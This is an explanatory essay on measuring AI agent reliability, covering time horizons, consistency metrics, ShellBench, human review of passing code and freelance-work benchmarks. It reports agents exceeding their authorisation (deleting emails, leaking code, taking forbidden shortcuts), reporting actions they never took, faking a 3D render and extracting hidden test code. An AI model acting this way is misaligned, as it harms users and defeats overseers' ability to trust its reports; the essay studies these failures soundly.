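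If horizons at every success threshold grow equally fast, a stricter threshold only delays when agents can do a given task. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. At four months per doubling, if an agent completes 16-hour tasks half the time, a successor would complete them 99% of the time about two years later. With the slope of Opus 4.6's success curve, the wait would be nearly four years. So the 50% horizon can be a poor guide to what to leave unsupervised today, as Marcus argues, even if the trend matters, as METR argues.

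Horizons at different success thresholds may not all grow equally fast. In August 2025, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Opus 4.6, half a year later, the ratio was about 10. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 discussion of the trend, noticed the widening gap and suspected measurement noise.

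METR's March analysis supports that suspicion. In it, a version with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version with a separate slope for each. With a common slope, the ratio between horizons at different success thresholds is the same for every model, so all horizons grow at the same rate. But this is weak evidence about 99% horizons, because an agent that fails more than 1% of even the easiest tasks has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes.

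### Why the constant failure rate does not fit

In Ord's model the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the measured ratios are 5.5 and 10. Noise in the human times explains part of the difference, since METR's rough corrections for it lower Opus 4.6's ratio to between about 4 and 6, depending on the method. The rest seems to be real, with agents failing more often than Ord's model predicts on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon and succeeding more often on much longer ones.

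An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. It might misunderstand the goal or choose a hopeless approach early on, and if it avoids both, the rest could be easier. Later analysts tested this by replacing Ord's formula with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate stays constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is lower. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites Gus Hamilton's estimates of κ, which are between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since abandoned the constant rate, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

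The same pattern appears if failure rates never change within a task but some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall 80% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 50% horizon about 4.9 hours, a ratio of nearly 7. On longer tasks, the agent already fails most of the hard ones, so adding more length lowers its overall success rate less. *Within-task hazards* shows that a success curve from many different tasks is not enough to distinguish this explanation from a failure rate that falls during a task.

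GPT-5's results suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. If it had an even chance of success on every task near its horizon, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of those tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. This doesn't rule out a declining failure rate as well.

The two explanations call for different kinds of checking. If failures come early, an owner could check the agent's plan after the first few steps and then leave it alone. If agents fail on certain kinds of task, a first hour without failure is reassuring mainly because it suggests the task was easy, and the owner would do better to learn which tasks to give the agent.

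### Where longer work is not harder

METR's method works only if agents succeed less often as tasks take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, agents do no worse on projects that took freelancers many hours than on shorter ones. A curve fitted to such results is flat or rises, so it gives no meaningful time horizon, the task length at which success drops to 50%.

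One likely reason is that freelance hours often measure the amount of work rather than its difficulty. Thirty similar product pictures take longer than one but aren't much harder. METR excludes tasks like this. It wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. Real work includes both kinds, so you can't predict whether an agent can do a job from its hours alone.

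OpenAI and Google also report much shorter horizons for their own research work than METR's chart suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. The ratios given for that date imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

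The size of the gap is doubtful. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from an index of scores on other benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. Some employee requests may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were impossible at every length, no agent could have an 80% horizon. But OpenAI reports a gap in the same direction, with its models doing worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. METR's horizons are therefore a good guide to progress on well-specified technical tasks, but a poor basis for deciding how many hours of ordinary work to hand over to an agent.

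### What would settle it

A better test would take several hundred tasks of different lengths from the work agents are meant to do. People who know the work would set the human completion times, and whoever needed each result would decide whether it was usable. The agents would attempt every task many times without help, and reviewers would record where each failed run went wrong. If failures within a single task mostly came early, the failure rate really would decline as a run goes on. If the rate stayed constant within each task but varied widely between tasks, differences in difficulty would explain the shape of the curve.

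Showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time on one-hour tasks would take 299 straight successes, each on a different task. That is more tasks than METR's entire January set contains. Timing one person on each would take about 300 hours of skilled work, which a company planning to leave agents unsupervised could easily afford.

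## Whether an agent that can do a task does it every time

On about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. That is harder to plan around than consistent failure would be. Most benchmarks report only the average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent fails a task every time or only sometimes.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton proposed measuring reliability separately from capability. They took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators ask how a system fails as well as how often. They defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

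### What the twelve metrics measure

*Consistency* means doing the same thing when given the same task again. Suppose an airline's agent gets the same refund request five times under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers with identical claims could then get different answers. Besides the outcome, the group measures whether the agent takes the same kinds of steps, whether their order is the same, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that needs three tool calls for a request one day and 47 the next is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

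*Robustness* is how well an agent copes with small changes. To measure it, the group divides the agent's success rate under a disturbance by its normal rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The disturbances are faults, such as a search tool returning an error; changes of format, such as "2025-01-15" becoming "Jan 15, 2025"; and rewordings of the request. A fragile agent might treat the search error as proof that there are no results, or book the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM".

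*Predictability* measures whether an agent's confidence helps its owner anticipate failures. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Good *calibration* means that the ratings match the success rates, so results with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Good *discrimination* means that the agent gives its successes higher ratings than its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% has perfect calibration, but its owner can't tell from the ratings which results to check. The Brier score, which reflects both properties, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

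*Safety* covers how often an agent breaks rules and how bad the consequences are. Two agents may each fail a fifth of their filing tasks, but one that puts documents in the wrong folder does far less damage than one that deletes them. An agent can also break a rule harmlessly, such as by skipping the identity check on a caller who happens to be the real customer. The group's overall reliability score is the mean of the other three headings, using the Brier score for predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

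### The consistency formula and its correction

To measure whether outcomes repeat, the group runs each task five times and calculates

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It then averages over all tasks.

| Success rate on one task (p) | Corrected formula | Original formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The original formula divided the spread of the results by the largest spread possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But it measured the spread of the results, and not the largest possible spread, with the sample variance, which includes a factor of K/(K − 1) for estimating the variance of a wider population from K observations. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for any task with mixed results. The formula gave −0.25, which the software replaced with zero, so an agent that succeeded four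 times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded twice. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the final version of the paper, credits four readers of the preprint with finding the mistake.

The corrected score can still mislead, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker got 16.7% of tasks right, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten others. With only five runs, the score also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs often produce mostly successes or mostly failures by chance.

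### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The group tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The τ-bench tasks simulate an airline's customer service, and the group used 26 of the 50 because the other 24 contain errors. The researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, altered the data formats, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%.

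Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA they were no more reliable.

Progress varied widely between metrics. Most agents already coped well with faults and changed formats, but some still had trouble with rewordings. Calibration improved a lot in recent models, meaning they became better at estimating how often they succeed overall. Discrimination, the ability to tell which of their answers are wrong, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

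The tracker's most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Checking the fifth of its results with the lowest confidence would probably catch not much more than a fifth of its failures.

### What the Princeton results can support

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the group calculated the overall reliability score. Robustness makes up a third of that score, and 12 of the 15 agents already score at least 0.92 on robustness, so that third has little room to rise. Outcome consistency can also fall as an agent improves, because an agent that used to fail a task every time becomes less consistent when it starts to succeed on some runs.

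The overall reliability score is also strongly correlated with accuracy, at about 0.92 across the 15 agents on the tracker. Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated, because an agent that always claimed complete certainty would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The more accurate agents are usually more reliable too, but reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, the failure rate falls by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the gap to a perfect reliability score falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

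Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become reliable anyway once they are capable enough. They agree that a model that never fails must be consistent, but point out that today's models are far from that. If an agent attempts each task five times and succeeds in 99% of runs on average, it must pass all five runs on at least 95% of tasks, however its failures are distributed. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs might not pass all five on any task, because it could fail once on each.

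Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, especially when one has only 26 tasks. The group used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and neither benchmark involves the long programming jobs on which agents have improved most. The study also doesn't include any model from autumn 2026.

### ShellBench and the models of autumn 2026

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models between 7 and 20 November. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, modelled on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. The agent has to search a realistic collection of files, typically 188, some of which are out of date or contradictory.

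The team tested 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, and ran each task three times at each setting. One of the 60 pairings of model and scaffold was missing, which left 53,100 runs. For 90 of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol graded the work against a list of requirements for correctness and safety. A run passed only if it met every requirement.

| Model | Single runs that pass | Tasks passed in all three runs | Runs that break a safety requirement |
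|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |
| All 12 models | 44.4% | 28.2% | 15.7% |

GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three runs on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. So it passed every run on about 65% of the tasks it passed at least once. The figure for all models together is 46%.

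Astra's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Over three runs, it passed about half of the tasks every time, failed a quarter every time and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. If it had had a 62.5% chance of passing each task on every run, it would have passed only 24% of them all three times. With enough repeated runs, an owner could identify many of the tasks not to give it.

Stronger models were also more repeatable. When one of Astra's runs passed, the other two also passed about 78% of the time, compared with 45% for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. This seems to conflict with Princeton's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, but Princeton's formula also counts repeated failure as consistency, whereas the share of tasks passed in all three runs counts only successes.

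Astra's ShellBench results give an outcome consistency of about 0.77 by Princeton's formula, while the four highest scores on the Princeton tracker are between 0.81 and 0.87. The tasks are too different for a ranking, but nothing in the comparison suggests that the newest models have solved the problem of inconsistent results.

ShellBench's pass rates probably understate how often the agents were useful. In one task, choosing a restaurant for dinner, 522 of 531 runs picked the right place, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others did not name all the files the choice was based on. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements to name sources and spot outdated information, Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

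The grader was inconsistent too. When the team had it grade 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail, so some of the mixed results must come from the grader rather than the agents. Human annotators agreed with it on 89.9% of the 278 individual decisions for which they had settled on an answer.

The scaffold made little difference on average, but it mattered for some models. Astra passed 65.3% of its runs in the Pi scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. An owner who moves a well-tested agent to a different scaffold could see its pass rate fall by about ten percentage points, even with the same model.

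### Getting the task right while breaking the rules

An agent can produce the right result and still do something its owner would have forbidden. Of the ShellBench runs that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% broke a safety requirement. In a task about freight bills, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 runs.

Some of these safety failures are less serious than they sound. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the requirement that agents failed most often was to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. Human annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in their sample. The true rate of harmful actions is probably well below 15.7%.

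Summer Yue's agent deleted emails that it was only supposed to suggest deleting. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and look for help on a forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code in a reply, then reports the correct fix.

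Across four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three scaffolds, the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Among runs in which the agent completed the task, it was 19.1%. Combinations that completed more tasks exceeded their authority just as often. The rate was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

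In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under the harmless pressures of normal work (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Developers may have trained their models harder against attacks than against taking too much initiative.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. This may simply mean that cautious agents both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after overstepping.

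Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. Agents completed the task within their limits in 75.7% of single runs, and all three times in 63.6% of cases. They overstepped their limits at least once in 24.3% of cases. That figure would have been about 47% if agents had overstepped at random at the overall rate of 19.2%. An agent that oversteps on a task is therefore likely to overstep on it again, so testing could reveal many of the dangerous tasks in advance.

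The rate of one breach in five tasks does not apply to ordinary tasks, because the researchers started from cases in which agents had gone wrong and built a temptation into each task. They also left the forbidden action possible, whereas a real owner could often block it. However, they counted only the breaches they had listed beforehand, so they may have missed others.

How often agents overstep depends heavily on the test. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that each contained an attractive unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models took forbidden steps at rates of 43% to 61%, and more capable models tended to overstep more. The limits were reasonable, since on 86% of the tasks at least one run finished without a breach. On ShellBench, by contrast, the three best models broke the fewest safety requirements. Stronger agents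 may be better both at finding shortcuts and at following ordinary requirements.

### What users report

Reports from real use show that these failures also happen outside tests, but not how often they happen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, found that in 261 of 695 cases the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

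Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for agents that had handled a job in a way the user did not expect, excluding cases where the agent wasn't able to do it. An AI classifier found such failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15.4% of the failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent had not taken (10.3%).

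These posts make up 2.7% of the total. That share isn't a failure rate, because many posts don't describe a task, people tend to write about unusual experiences, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. Most of the posts came from communities interested in programming or in running models at home.

The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the 23 types. The types users rated most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control. These are opinions about short written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Still, they suggest that an owner who sees no problems may be missing serious ones. One participant no longer trusted the agent's summary of its changes and always read the actual changes.

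### How much reliability is enough

Whether 90% reliability is good enough depends on whether someone can catch the failures before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between an assistant, whose suggestions a person reviews, and an automatic system, whose output takes effect immediately. An agent that fails one time in ten can still be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own and failed unpredictably.

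How reliable an agent must be to work unchecked depends on the cost of checking a result and the loss from an error that nobody catches. If checking catches every error, it is worthwhile when the failure rate multiplied by that loss is greater than the cost of the check, so the highest failure rate at which an owner should skip checking is the cost divided by the loss. With a $5 check and a $50 loss, that is one failure in ten. With a $50,000 loss, it is one in 10,000, and an owner would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets that limit. In aviation, where a failure can kill hundreds of people, the target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

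Owners can also reduce the damage from each failure instead of the failure rate. They can have the agent work on a copy, delay its outgoing emails or deny it permission to delete. These safeguards work well for actions that software can detect, but less well when what the agent may do depends on context. In one ShellBench task, for example, the agent had to use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment without mentioning the entry in its reply.

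The most useful new evidence would come from running the autumn 2026 models on Princeton's benchmarks and on longer work, with people grading the results. Higher accuracy automatically brings some consistency, so researchers should compare old and new models at the same success rate, say 80%, by giving the newer models harder tasks. If the newer models then passed every run on more of those tasks, they would have become more dependable as well as more capable. Their confidence ratings should also improve, so that checking the least confident fifth of the results would catch most failures on open-ended tasks like GAIA's.

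## Whether passing a test means the work would be accepted

Benchmarks usually use automated tests to decide whether a coding agent has solved a problem. On a real project, a maintainer responsible for the shared code decides whether to accept a change, and can reject one that passes every test. In a study published in March 2026, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests.

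### What maintainers thought of code that passed

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had screened for tests that would reject a valid fix. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models wrote for 95 of the problems. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

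The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, but METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a change. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, so METR used that rate as a baseline and divided every acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

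After adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the grader on about 58% of problems and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

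The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for such human work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end.

Maintainers might also have been rejecting good work over minor details. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections to human code were small. METR therefore tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The agents still scored only about half as high as they did with the automated grader.

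Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the reported problem. Someone who leaves an agent unsupervised can tolerate clumsy code for a while, although it makes later changes harder. The other two faults mean the software doesn't work, and the tests missed them. How often each reason came up varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes that did not fix the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

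METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The chance to revise matters a lot when a programmer works alongside an agent, but less when the agent is unsupervised, because an owner who never reads the result can't send it back.

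METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this favoured the agents. The reviews were also less realistic because the problems were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The grader seems to have rarely rejected good work, because when maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems, they found valid fixes for only one.

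The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the size of the gap today is unknown. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than pass rates. That difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the field at their release.

### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

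Code is unusual in having tests. Nobody can write a program that decides whether an advertisement or a bathroom design is good enough to pay for, so the Remote Labor Index relies on people to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. Most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for clients on the marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They include product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

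An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three people compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

Pairs of judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect the rate to drop as agents improve. The judges spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison, so they could have missed hidden faults. To limit this risk, the researchers checked every success a second time.

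In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5%. They were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and missing parts in 36%, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that score, along with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Several other reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give 16.1% for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had scored only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, which would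 be 14.6% of all 240 projects if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The newer figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably scored the missing projects later.

Fable 5 was still first on Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, on 23 July, and the stronger models released since then seem to have no published scores. The rate was rising fast, so 15.8% is probably well below what the best agents could do in December.

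Some of the increase came from better working conditions for the agents. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. Better models probably explain most of the rise, though. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and still scored below 4%.

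One of the July projects supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a bathroom, and asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesign. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it, and would have found the problem when a builder or another designer needed the model. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to detect the fake, and the Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge accepted far too much of the newer AI models' work.

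None of the three Fable 5 deliverables that the Center for AI Safety displayed would pass as finished work, although the model did not fake its bathroom. Its engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were flawed.

### The Berkeley benchmark

Human judges are slow and expensive, which is one reason the index has so few recent scores. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by the University of California, Berkeley tried to test professional work without them. The team collected 1,490 tasks from more than 250 experts in 55 fields. The experts contributed projects they had already finished, which had often taken days or weeks, along with a correct result. Scripts compare the agent's files with that result, and the team rejected tasks that could be scored only by asking a model whether the answer looked right.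 If part of a task, such as a video clip, needs an AI judge, the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

In June 2026 the best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38% of the easiest group, 23% of the middle group and none of the hardest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gives 26.2% for the same combination, so the overall pass rate can only be stated as about one in four.

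The 24% pass rate is also out of date. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the team's research centre, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.6% in July. In November the best result in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* was 45.9%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Part of that increase comes from a change of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of the 122 tasks in the new version, but 38.2% in the archived version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. For GPT-6 Astra the difference is 8 points. So on roughly the original tasks, the best pass rate rose from 24% to at least 38% within months. The remaining increase to 45.9% may be due as much to the new tasks as to better agents.

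### Why the scores are so far apart

OpenAI's GDPval gives much more favorable results. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager prepares a price quotation for medical equipment. Experts compare the AI's file with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47% of the time, as CoinGeek reported. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of the time (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

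A win-or-tie rate of 74% is better than parity, because two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win or tie 57% of their comparisons. But about one file in four was still worse than the professional's. A winning file can also contain errors, since the professional's version may have some too.

There is little data on this measure for the newest models. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs GDPval tasks on new models, but it has an AI judge compare the models' work with each other's, so its ratings don't show how often a model's work matches a person's.

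| Benchmark | Work | What counts as a success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research, writing and office files | An expert prefers the AI's file or declares a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional computer work in 55 fields | The result passes every scripted check | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | An AI judge finds the facts that a rubric lists | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
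| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D work | Most judges think a client would accept it | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The results in this table have different dates, but improvements in models over time explain little of the spread, because the same model can score at both ends of it. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval and had an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although its reasoning effort was set higher for GDPval.

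The choice of tasks probably matters most. GDPval tasks mainly require text and Microsoft Office files, which language models are good at producing, while Remote Labor Index tasks require visual or audio work. Some developers also choose hard tasks on purpose. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks used AI to make them harder. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, restricted their benchmark to fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. None of these scores is an estimate of the share of all office work that agents can do.

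Tasks also differ in how much the agent has to work out for itself. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent everything it needs and nothing else. That is realistic for a freelancer, but an employee usually gets a short request and has to find the relevant files among many others. APEX-Agents adds unrelated projects and duplicate files to imitate this. *DAYJOB* (October 2026) goes further by giving the agent a brief request and a large workspace.

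The standard of success can change a score by 30 points even when the work is the same. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam when graders gave credit for partly correct results, compared with 45.9% when they counted only full passes. The higher figure is a reasonable guide to how much work is left for a person who will finish the task, but someone who plans to use the result without reading it needs the lower one.

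Finally, the tests differ in how many chances an agent gets to revise its work. In METR's study, an agent submitted one change and got no feedback. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent can now revise its work many times in response to another agent's criticism, and judges see only the final version. This is a fair test of unsupervised work if the owner runs the same critic, but it is less informative about an agent working without one.

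### How a score can be too high

METR's maintainers found bad changes that had passed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the tests in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified after finding design flaws and leaked solutions in the older one. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

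OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each one. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken and the engineers 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. It has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

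Some of the faults raise scores and others lower them. If the tests cover only part of the requested feature, an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Other tests require details that the instructions don't mention, so working fixes fail.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% score must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for most of those points. Models could also have guessed the unstated details or been trained on the original fixes, since the public tasks come from public projects.

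Graders that look for particular facts may give an agent credit for listing many possible answers because one of them is right. A colleague who received such a list would still have to find out which answer to use. In September 2026, Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, introduced a judge that gives these lists a score of zero, and told agents not to submit them (Mercor, 2026). It also rewrote tasks that had more than one defensible answer. Scores from before and after these changes are not comparable.

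An agent may also find the answer instead of working it out, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code in METR's tests. Web access makes this harder to prevent. Some of the professionals' results in the Remote Labor Index are online, so its developers block the sites that host them. Brand and Burnham point out that other sites may have copies. About 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for an analysis from the standpoint of a past date, such as the outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent working in 2026 can look up what happened. The Berkeley team stores its reference results where the agent can't reach them and keeps about 90% of its tasks private.

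Test scores also depend on the scaffold, the setup in which a model runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of interactive puzzles, and the foundation that runs it records results with a standard setup and with one adapted to the developer's models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features the 99.9% prominently. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

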